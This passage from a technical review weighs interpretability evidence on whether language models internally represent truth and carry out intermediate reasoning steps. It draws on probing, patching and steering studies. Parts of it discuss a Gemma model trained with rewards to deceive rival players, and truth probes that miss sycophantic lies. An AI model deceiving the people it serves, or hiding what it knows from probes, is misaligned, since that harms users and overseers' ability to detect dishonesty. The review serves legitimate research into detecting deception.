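Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the best-known plots of this kind. They ran simple true and false statements through LLaMA models and projected the hidden states with PCA. The true and false statements formed separate groups. PCA can't create gaps that aren't in the full space, so the groups are also separate in the hidden states. Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models "linearly represent the truth" of such statements.

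Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found the same split in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but only for some statements. They asked the model to judge statements as "True" or "False" and plotted the hidden state just before its answer. For statements that place a city in a country, the true and false ones began to separate at layer 8 and remained distinct through layer 32, the last. For two collections of open-domain statements, CommonClaim and CounterFact, true and false statements were mixed at every layer.

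PCA probably separates true city statements from false ones because the statements differ in little else. Open-domain statements vary much more in wording and grammar, so PCA shows those differences instead. In line with this, Long and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements could still distinguish true from false in the open-domain collections.

The model's own errors can't fully explain the collapse. It classified 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly, but only 75% of CounterFact and 76% of CommonClaim. If the model sorted statements into "true" and "false" groups, about a quarter of the points from those two datasets would be in the wrong group, but the plot would still show two groups, even without colour.

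The plots of city facts don't show whether the groups represent the truth of a statement or the answer the model is about to give. The model's answer matched the truth for 97% of simple statements with a neutral instruction, and for only 10% with an instruction to answer incorrectly. So within either plot, colouring the points by truth or by answer would show nearly the same two groups.

### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

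In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind of truth, the correctness of a model's own answers. They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama 3 8B. The model might complete this with "Chicago", which is wrong but closely linked to Obama. For a person it has no information about, it might name a city with no link to that person.

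Cheang and colleagues told these mistakes apart by blocking attention from the tokens that name the subject and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called a mistake an associated hallucination if the probabilities changed more than they did on average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

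In a t-SNE plot of last-token states at layer 25, the unassociated hallucinations formed their own cluster, while the associated ones largely overlapped with the correct answers. Two measures of cluster separation showed the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate correct answers from each kind of hallucination. They report AUROC, the chance that a random example from one group gets a higher score than a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed one gives 0.

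| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probe does, without any access to the model. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

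The evidence supports this for the plot, but an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates correct answers from associated mistakes. However, Cheang and colleagues divided the mistakes by reliance on the subject and did not divide the correct answers. Their threshold was the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. If those lie in the cluster of unassociated hallucinations, the cluster reflects weak recall, but if they lie with the other correct answers, it reflects something closer to truth.

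Training the model to refuse showed a similar difference. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model declined to answer 82% of new prompts of that kind, but also 29.5% of prompts it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated ones, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that kind. This training changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show whether the original model used the difference.

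### Separating truth from polarity

For statements that the model reads, the best-studied confound is polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions, t_G and t_P. They describe the hidden state of a statement as approximately

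h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average state for statements on the same subject. The number τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

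In these examples, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A model could compute τp by detecting that "Paris" and "France" are associated. On affirmative statements, this would produce clean clusters of true and false statements even if the model had no representation of truth.

Affirmative statements can't reveal the difference, because τ and τp are equal for all of them. Their true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe based on this difference scores statements along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, truth moves the hidden state along t_G − t_P instead. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the effect of truth on the probe's score is proportional to

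(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer, and ranks them backwards if t_P is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found both outcomes in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 0.1. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. The probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the failure. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 0.33. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for the larger share, and the probe began to work on negated statements too.

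Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and called the pattern universal. Poulis and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects a stage in the model's processing, because Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be about equally strong. Both findings can be right, since the pattern occurs in many models but a cluster plot can show different things at different layers. A plot from an early layer may show which names go together, while one from a later layer is more likely to show truth.

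Poulis and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the later direction is about truth. They trained a probe on correct and incorrect sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on city statements, including negated statements and pairs joined by "and". At layer 25, its average AUROC was 0.96. The sums contain no cities or countries, so the probe can't have learned which names go together. The prompts were statements with no question, so the probe was probably not reading an answer the model was about to give.

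### Truth or the answer the model should give

When a model does have to answer, a probe for truth may instead be detecting the answer the model should give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the truth and that answer can differ. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the letters for 0 and 1 change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

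| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on these trials to predict either one gives identical weights. On rival trials the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth is 1 minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer.

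Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted to both kinds of trial, reached 1.000 for truth. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the first probe's low score isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

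The probe might be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts that required the model to infer the bit by comparing two numbers under a rule that changed between trials. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. A direct copy of a token in the prompt would probably have been readable earlier. But this version deceived rivals less reliably than the model trained with rewards, so the result doesn't directly carry over to that model.

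The same ambiguity affects the probes of Long and colleagues. They trained a separate probe for each instruction, and under any one instruction, the prescribed answer is either always the truth or always its opposite. High accuracy under both truthful and deceptive instructions therefore doesn't show that the same truth signal is present under both.

### One kind of truth or several

Even a probe that avoids these confounds may work for only one kind of truth. Azizian and colleagues found that the directions for correct answers on different tasks were nearly perpendicular and took this as evidence against a shared representation of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, question this inference. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical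 judgements. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others.

Ying and colleagues explain why perpendicular probes can still agree. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, including those in which the hidden states hardly vary. They instead compare two probes with weights w_A and w_B by

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the hidden states have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.001 in the other two. The ordinary cosine similarity is 1/10 = 0.1, so the probes look almost unrelated. The adjusted similarity is 1/1.009 = 0.99, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first dimension. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

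Ordinary truth probes failed to transfer to two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In one, the model switched its answer to the one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. In this second case, the AUROC should have been near 0 if the probes tracked literal truth, or near 1 if they tracked the role. It was near neither, so the prompt seems to have disrupted the signal the probes had learned.

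Chat training appears to contribute to the probes' failure on lies that please the user. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. But such a probe can succeed even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose a model records the truth of factual statements in one coordinate and the honesty of its replies to users in another, and each coordinate is 0 when it doesn't apply. The direction (1, 1) then separates true statements from false ones and honest replies from dishonest ones. Ying and colleagues also suggest that general directions may be mixtures of this kind. Testing the joint probe on a kind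 of lie absent from its training data would help show whether the model has a general representation of truth.

Probes can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Probes also did poorly on sums with more than one operation. Poulis and colleagues didn't measure how well the model itself judged these statements, so the probes may have failed because the model couldn't work out the truth rather than because it represented the truth differently.

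Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise a different problem, which is that most probes have to classify every statement as true or false. Their tests included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned about. Across 16 models, common probes frequently and confidently classified these statements as true or false, so the probes do not reliably measure what a model treats as true.

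Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained separate probes for true, false and neither. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, which they take as evidence that models don't represent truth on a single axis. The finding is also compatible with one axis for truth and another for familiarity. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 1) on these two axes, false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, 0), subtracting the average of the other two groups gives a direction of (1.5, 0.5) for true statements and (−1.5, 0.5) for false ones. The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.8 rather than the −1 of exact opposites, although truth has only one axis in this example.

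### Pushing hidden states towards truth

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether truth directions affect the output. They found that shifting hidden states along a truth direction could make the model label false statements as true and true ones as false. They compared a direction from logistic regression with the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. The two probes generalised about equally well, but shifting along the difference between averages changed the model's answers more. As with the yes-or-no model, a probe's accuracy isn't a good guide to which direction will change the output.

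Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared truth directions on three criteria: how well they classify new statements of the same type, how well they generalise to other types, and whether they change the output. For the third, they gave the model the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and moved its last hidden state forwards or backwards along a truth direction. They measured the log-probability of the true ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

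(L⁺ − L⁻) − (R⁺ − R⁻)

where L and R are the changes for the true and the random ending, and the signs show which way the state moved. If the two steps change the true ending by +0.3 and −0.3 and the random one by +0.1 and −0.1, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. To compare models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided the effect by the leftover variation and took the absolute value.

| Truth direction | Size of the effect | Classification and generalisation |
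|---|---|---|
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method | 0.439 | Best |
| Bürger and colleagues' general direction | 0.411 | Weaker |
| Difference between averages | 0.155 | Weaker |

In pooled results for 16 models and three datasets, Bürger and colleagues' direction affects the output almost as much as the best direction, although it is a less reliable classifier. The difference between averages has the smallest effect here but did well in Marks and Tegmark's test, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the experiment.

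The absolute value makes these numbers hard to interpret. It counts a step that makes the true ending less likely the same as one that makes it more likely, and even directions with no real effect would average above 0. The edit also comes before the ending. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves argue that the beginning of a statement has no truth value yet, so the edit adds a signal where the model would not normally have one. The test measures whether a truth direction makes certain endings more likely, but not whether the model uses that direction to judge a finished statement.

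Ying and colleagues removed general truth directions from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and then found specific directions in what remained. They added 14 specific directions and one general direction, one at a time, at layer 15 while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type (such as another person's name) to see whether the added direction shifted the model toward the correct answer or the wrong one.

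Most of the specific directions helped, and they raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The first change makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the second makes it about 7% less likely. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and minimal when it favoured the wrong one, so the edits changed the model's confidence more than its answers. Testing random directions of the same length would show how large a change to expect from any edit.

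The negative result for the general direction is weak evidence that the model never uses a general notion of truth. Ying and colleagues point out that the questions test only factual knowledge, while the general direction also reflects whether the model is giving in to a user. The direction specific to those answers lowered the difference even more. A fairer test would include questions from every domain used to find the general direction.

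Jayabahu's game shows a larger gap between decoding the truth and changing the model's answers. A probe perfectly decoded the true bit in the deceptive Gemma model, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even with steps longer than a typical hidden state. In a less deceptive version of Gemma, steering along the accurate direction moved the rate at which the model told a rival the truth when the bit was 1 between 37% and 52%. Steering along a direction fitted only to ally trials, which was wrong about the truth on rival trials, moved that rate between 16% and 93%. This may be because the prescribed answer is closer to what the model outputs.

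### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a truth direction affect the output. They told Gemma 2 9B to judge statements incorrectly and reconstructed Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20. This direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to write each hidden state as a sum of features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

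w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Features with large values of w·dᵢ align most closely with the probe, but they contribute nothing to its output if they are never active. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by w·dᵢ and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. The table shows how many answers changed when the team removed different sets of features.

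| Removed from the hidden states | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked highly for both the probe and the output | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | Under 1% |

Removing the best-aligned features moved the hidden states more than twice as far as removing the shared ones, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. But choosing features by their effect on the output gives the shared set an advantage. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, while an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%.

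The result warns against explaining a probe by its geometry, but the model may still use the truth direction. Removing the whole direction changed far more answers than removing random features, and removing only the 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation had almost the same effect. 82% of answers stayed the same, possibly because the model used copies of the information in other directions or layers.

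The changes are also consistent with a signal of truth, because most of them made a correct answer wrong. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". The share of correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, a drop of 58 answers, so 74 of the 90 changes must have made a right answer wrong and 16 must have made a wrong answer right. At most four of those 74 were changes to "True", so at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements.

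The features seem to push the model towards "True" on true statements, even though it was instructed to answer incorrectly, and removing them made it more likely to follow that instruction. If the model had first classified each statement as true or false and then reversed the result, removing evidence that a statement is true should instead have led to more "True" answers.

### Which tests the claims pass

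There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. For example, a text that places Rome in Japan is more likely to misplace the next city too. A model can therefore predict later statements better if it represents whether earlier ones were true. The small model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. The researchers also found support for this pattern in pretrained language models.

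Through this mechanism, a model can use truth to predict text. Together with the probe that transferred from sums to city facts and the edits that changed answers, the mechanism is good evidence that models represent the truth of simple statements and that this representation sometimes affects their output. There is much weaker evidence that a single, general representation of truth guides everything a model writes. None of these studies tested whether models use truth in their reasoning, so the table covers only the earlier tests.

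| Claim about what the model represents | Groups in a plot | Decodable on new examples | Other properties ruled out | Output depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple factual statements | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes in later layers, fails in early ones | Partly passes: edits change some answers |
| Truth of open-domain statements | Fails | Passes, at least in part | Not settled | Not tested directly |
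| Truth of counting statements and longer sums | Fails | Partly passes | Not settled | Not tested |
| Correctness of the model's own answers | Passes only for unassociated mistakes | Strong for unassociated mistakes, weak for associated ones | Fails: the subject's popularity explains much of it | Not tested |
| The true bit, as distinct from the prescribed answer | Not tested | Passes with training on both kinds of trial | Passes for the prescribed answer | Mostly fails: steering rarely makes the deceptive Gemma model truthful |
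| One general sense of truth | Not tested | Passes with training on all domains, fails to transfer to some lies | Not settled: the direction may be a mixture | Fails on factual questions, not tested on other domains |

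## What a claim about reasoning needs beyond evidence of use

A model can use a property of a question without using it to work out the answer. In the earlier example of "17 + 25 =", swapping the task marker made the model answer "positive" instead of "42", but this revealed nothing about how the model adds.

A claim about reasoning has to name something that the model works out on the way to its answer. A good test of such a claim has three parts:

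1. The researcher names an intermediate result that has a definite value for each problem, such as the first sum in a two-step calculation.
2. The model computes this value before it gives the answer, and doesn't just copy it from the prompt.
3. When the researcher replaces the value with a different one, the answer changes to the one that follows from the new value and the rest of the problem.

Task vectors pass a test much like the third, but they specify which operation to apply, not the result of an earlier step.

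A model that fails this test may still reason, because it may reach the answer in a way the researcher didn't expect. And a pocket calculator could pass it, so people can disagree about whether passing counts as reasoning. Researchers can avoid most of this dispute by naming the computation they think the model performs.

### What each hypothesis predicts for a two-step sum

Take the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, A = ?". The value of B is 6 and the answer is 7. A second problem, "A = 5 + B, B = 1 + 3, A = ?", has a B of 4 and an answer of 9. A researcher saves the hidden state of the punctuation mark after B's equation in the second problem and patches it into the same place in the first. The new answer depends on what later steps take from the patched state:

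| What later steps take from the patched state | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + (2 + 4) | 7 |
| Only that the problem is about arithmetic | 1 + (2 + 4) | 7 |
| The last digit of B's equation | 1 + (2 + 3) | 6 |
| The value of B | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| The final answer of the second problem | 9 | 9 |

Only an answer of 5 supports the claim that the model has worked out B and uses it to calculate A. General damage could also produce a 5 now and then, but it would not keep producing the predicted answer across hundreds of problems with different numbers.

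The second problem needs to be one for which the hypotheses predict different answers. If it were "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", the last three hypotheses would all predict 6. The swap would then show that the state affects the answer, but not whether it carries a digit, an intermediate result or the answer itself.

### When intermediate values become decodable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, ran probes and swaps on problems of this kind. CoT stands for chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer. Given "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the model repeats the equations, then writes "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". The prompt contains three solved examples in this format, and the models solve nearly all the problems.

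For each variable, layer and token position, the researchers trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value, and tested it on 2,000 others. If a probe could predict A from the problem statement, the written steps might play no part in finding the answer. If no probe could predict A until the model had started writing the steps, the model would probably be working the answer out as it writes.

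An earlier version of the study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used the same kinds of problem and reached a different conclusion. These are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step problem:

| Version | Could the same sum occur in training and test? | B, before the steps | B, during the steps | A, before the steps | A, during the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
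| 2024 | Yes | 99.7% | 100% | 54.7% | 100% |
| 2026 | No | 50.5% | 100% | 17.9% | At least 97% |

In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve one-step subproblems before they start writing, but in the later version they concluded that models work out both values while writing.

Memorisation by the probe probably explains the change. B is always a sum or difference of two digits with a single-digit result, and there are only 110 of these. Each one appeared about 90 times on average in the 10,000 problems used to train the earlier probes. A probe could detect the digits 2 and 3 in the hidden state and learn that this combination has the label 5, even if the model hadn't added them. To prevent this in the later version, the researchers kept every expression in the test problems out of the training problems. Other changes to the setup may also have contributed.

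Even the remaining 50.5% may overstate what the model has worked out, because a linear probe can do part of the addition itself if the hidden state represents the sizes of the two digits along separate directions. The 17.9% for A is probably the success rate of always guessing the most common value, since five of the other eight models scored 17.8%.

The same change reversed a second conclusion. Some problems included a variable C that the answer didn't depend on. The earlier probes read C with 99.1% accuracy before the written steps, and Kudo and colleagues inferred that the model calculates everything and then ignores what it doesn't need. The later probes reached only 43.7%, and Kudo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may skip unnecessary calculations. But in the same problems, the later probes read the necessary variable B with only 47.7% accuracy before the written steps,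 so the model hardly seems to treat the two variables differently at that stage.

During the steps, B first passes 90% accuracy at the token just before the model writes "5". A model that reliably writes the right digit must have that information by then, so the probe result is unsurprising. It is still useful because the researchers can use it to choose where and when to intervene.

### Replacing the intermediate values

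In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues patched states from a problem with "B = 2 + 3" into one with "B = 2 + 4". They replaced the states of the last digit and the punctuation mark after it, from layer 12 upwards. When the model then wrote its own steps, its answer changed from 7 to 6. The patch worked this way in all 2,000 test problems. Patching the states of the final question's tokens instead never changed the answer.

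The two problems differ only in one digit, and the patch covers that digit. We therefore can't tell from this swap whether the model passed on the sum, or passed on a 3 and did the addition later.

In a second test, the researchers made the same patch but supplied the original written steps, which still contained "2 + 4". The answer stayed at 7 in all 2,000 problems, so the patched states affected the answer only by changing what the model wrote.

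The 2026 version maps this route in more detail. Kudo and colleagues divided the hidden states into blocks of one equation by four layers, patched one block at a time, and measured how often the next number matched the one in the source problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, apart from patches within the equation that the model was completing, they found three links:

- Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the written steps changed the number that the model wrote after "B =".
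- Patching "B = 5" changed the number that it inserted into "A = 1 + …".
- Patching "A = 1 + 5" changed the final answer.

Patching B's equation in the problem statement had almost no effect on the value of B that the model wrote. It had a weak effect in models from other families.

These results come close to meeting the criterion. The second link is the clearest case because B has a named value that the model has computed, and replacing it makes the model continue with the new value. The change then reaches the answer through the third link. But the patched states include those of the written digit, so the experiment shows that the model uses its written steps as working notes, not that it could calculate with B without writing it down.

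The success measure also misses some effects. In Kudo and colleagues' example, the source problem has A = 1 + B with B = 6, and the target has A = 2 + B with B = 4. Replacing only the target's B with the source's should give 2 + 6 = 8, but only the source's answer of 7 counts as a success. A low success rate for a patch that changes only B therefore isn't evidence that the final answer doesn't depend on B. The three links don't have this problem, because each patched equation contains every number that the next step needs.

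Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation, at least in this setting. They point out that studies that edited the text of the steps, often on other kinds of question, found that answers depended less on the steps. This weaker dependence is plausible for questions that a model can answer from memory. The nine models in Kudo and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the problems need at most three short calculations.

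### Separable steps and separable operations

Most studies of reasoning in hidden states don't have known intermediate values. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on maths word problems. They prompted the models to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and saved the hidden state of the token just before each marker. In t-SNE plots, these states formed regions by step number, which became more distinct in deeper layers. A probe distinguished the first step from all other points with an accuracy above 0.99 at every layer.

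The probe probably succeeds on Step 1 for a trivial reason. The token before "Step 1" is normally the last token of the prompt, which is likely the same for every question. The tokens before later steps come from the end of a sentence or line the model has written. A probe can separate these by the token alone, which would explain why it succeeds even at the lowest layer, before the model has done much processing.

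Steps 3 to 5 are harder to explain this way, because probes need deeper layers to separate them well. But the step number coincides with the distance from the start of the answer and with the number in the previous marker. A model that has just finished Step 4 needs to write "Step 5" next, so it has to keep count. Even if swapping hidden states made the model jump from Step 2 to "Step 5", that might show only that the state controls the numbering, not that the model uses it to solve the problem.

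Sun and colleagues argue that the probes detect progress in reasoning, because probes trained on the fixed format also worked on answers written without format instructions. For Steps 2 to 4, the best layers reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.84. If the test data kept their natural mix of steps, this is only slightly better than always guessing the more common class. Answers averaged about 4.5 steps plus the final answer marker, so a classifier that always predicted "not Step 2" would be right about 1 − 1/5.5 = 82% of the time. The two classes had equal weight in training, so the probes may well have learned more than this, but AUROC would show it better than accuracy. Position also remains a confound, since the third paragraph of an answer comes later than the first in any format.

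Asking the model to number its steps from 3 could separate numbering from progress, because its second step would be labeled "Step 4". A probe trained on ordinary answers would classify the state before that step as Step 4 if the probe relies on numbering, and as Step 2 if it relies on progress.

Sun and colleagues did intervene. They calculated the average path of hidden states in correct solutions and pushed the model's hidden states back towards that path whenever they moved too far from it. On six-step problems, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0%, which fits 13 more correct answers out of 171. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with up to five steps. They also made solutions longer by steering the model away from the states that come before a final answer, and shorter by steering it towards them.

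The length results suggest that the model uses a signal about whether it is finished. Neither intervention replaces a value the model has calculated, so neither can show that a step's result leads to the answer. Sun and colleagues also do not describe a comparison with random edits of the same size, which would help interpret the gain in accuracy.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, grouped passages by the kind of work they do instead of by their number. GPT-5 read the reasoning that three models had written and gave each passage one of eight labels, such as recall, deduction or arithmetic. Its label matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. The researchers then compared how well different sources of information predict the label, using AUROC averaged over the eight operations:

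| Model | Position in the text only | Words of the passage only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

These comparisons control for the obvious confounds better than most studies do. The probes also scored between 0.916 and 0.973 among passages from similar positions, and 0.919 on Qwen3-8B passages containing words typical of a different operation. Position and vocabulary alone therefore don't explain the separation.

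However, GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader can recover them from it. The word-based baseline only counts the words in the passage, ignoring their order and any context outside the passage. The gap between 0.849 and 0.937 shows that the hidden states combine words and context better than word counts do, but not that they contain a record of reasoning beyond what the model has written.

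Jeong and colleagues also blocked attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it. This weakened the signal for the passage's operation, so the signal depends on earlier text. Because the researchers didn't check whether the answer changed, the experiment shows how the representation forms but not what it does. They describe their work as mainly diagnostic.

The probes identified the type of operation almost as well when the passage contained an error. In solutions with wrong final answers, they scored 0.955 on passages with a factual error and 0.971 on passages without one. The signal that marks a passage as arithmetic therefore can't be the result of the sum. It is closer to the task marker in the "17 + 25 =" example, although a model might well use it to decide what kind of step comes next.

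### Steering between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether such a signal affects behaviour. They compared questions that call for reasoning, including maths problems, with questions that call for recall, such as facts about well-known people or places. GPT-4o sorted the questions in MMLU-Pro, a mixed benchmark, into the two groups. PCA plots of last-token states showed the groups on opposite sides in four base models, across six datasets. The researchers used the difference between the two groups' average states as a reasoning direction.

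They then added this direction for reasoning questions and subtracted it for recall questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on maths word problems, for example, rose from 49.0% to 53.1%. Some of this consistency is to be expected, because the researchers chose the sign by the type of question and tuned the strength on validation questions, so a direction that didn't help could end up with a strength close to zero.

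Varying the strength of the push gives better evidence. In all four models, pushing towards reasoning raised accuracy on the maths problems, while pushing towards recall raised accuracy on the recall questions. General damage to the model would not produce both improvements. One example also shows a change of approach. Llama was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. It first calculated a quarter of the original speed, but after a push towards recall, it correctly stated that the speed doesn't depend on frequency.

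Steering also raised accuracy from 0 to 21% on 184 questions selected because Llama had answered them incorrectly and their hidden states fell on the "wrong" side. This result needs more caution. Since every answer was wrong at the start, accuracy could not fall. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so picking new answers at random would give about 10%.

The evidence supports an influence of this direction on how some models approach a question. It doesn't show that the direction "mediates" reasoning in the sense of carrying the steps. A direction that switches a model between calculating and recalling can improve accuracy without encoding any of the numbers in the calculation.

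### Swaps between two runs of the same question

Two other 2026 studies patch hidden states between runs of the same question. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt that asks for the correct option of a multiple-choice question and another that asks for the incorrect options. Both prompts end with an extra token that has no meaning of its own. In PCA plots for Qwen2.5-7B, this token's states from the two prompts are mixed together at layer 1, clearly separate at layer 11 and less separate at layer 27. *StateSwap* then swaps the token's states between the two runs over a range of middle layers.

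After the swap, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and prompt type. Replacing the states with zeros or random values disrupted the responses much more than the swap did, so the content of the states matters. But the pattern doesn't look like a transfer of strategy. On one benchmark, GLM-4-9B scored 66.5% when asked for the correct option and 68.7% when asked for the incorrect ones. If the swap had exchanged the two strategies, the scores should have switched too. Instead, both rose, to 69.2% and 72.4% respectively. The swapped state may have helped because it combined information from two readings of the same question.

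To test whether the model reasons by elimination, researchers would need to specify which options it has eliminated. Suppose it has ruled out options A, B and C and answers D. Inserting a hidden state from a run that has ruled out A, B and D should then make it answer C. A general rise in accuracy doesn't test this prediction.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) patched hidden states from every token of written reasoning into a prompt that asks for the answer alone. They labelled a state "recovering" if the patched run gave the correct answer and "failed" if not. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of states were recovering. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks.

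For each question, they then computed a direction by subtracting half the average of its failed states from the average of its recovering states. They rotated the last state of the prompt onto this direction at layer 29, before the model began its direct answer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% |
| Written reasoning | 69% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% |
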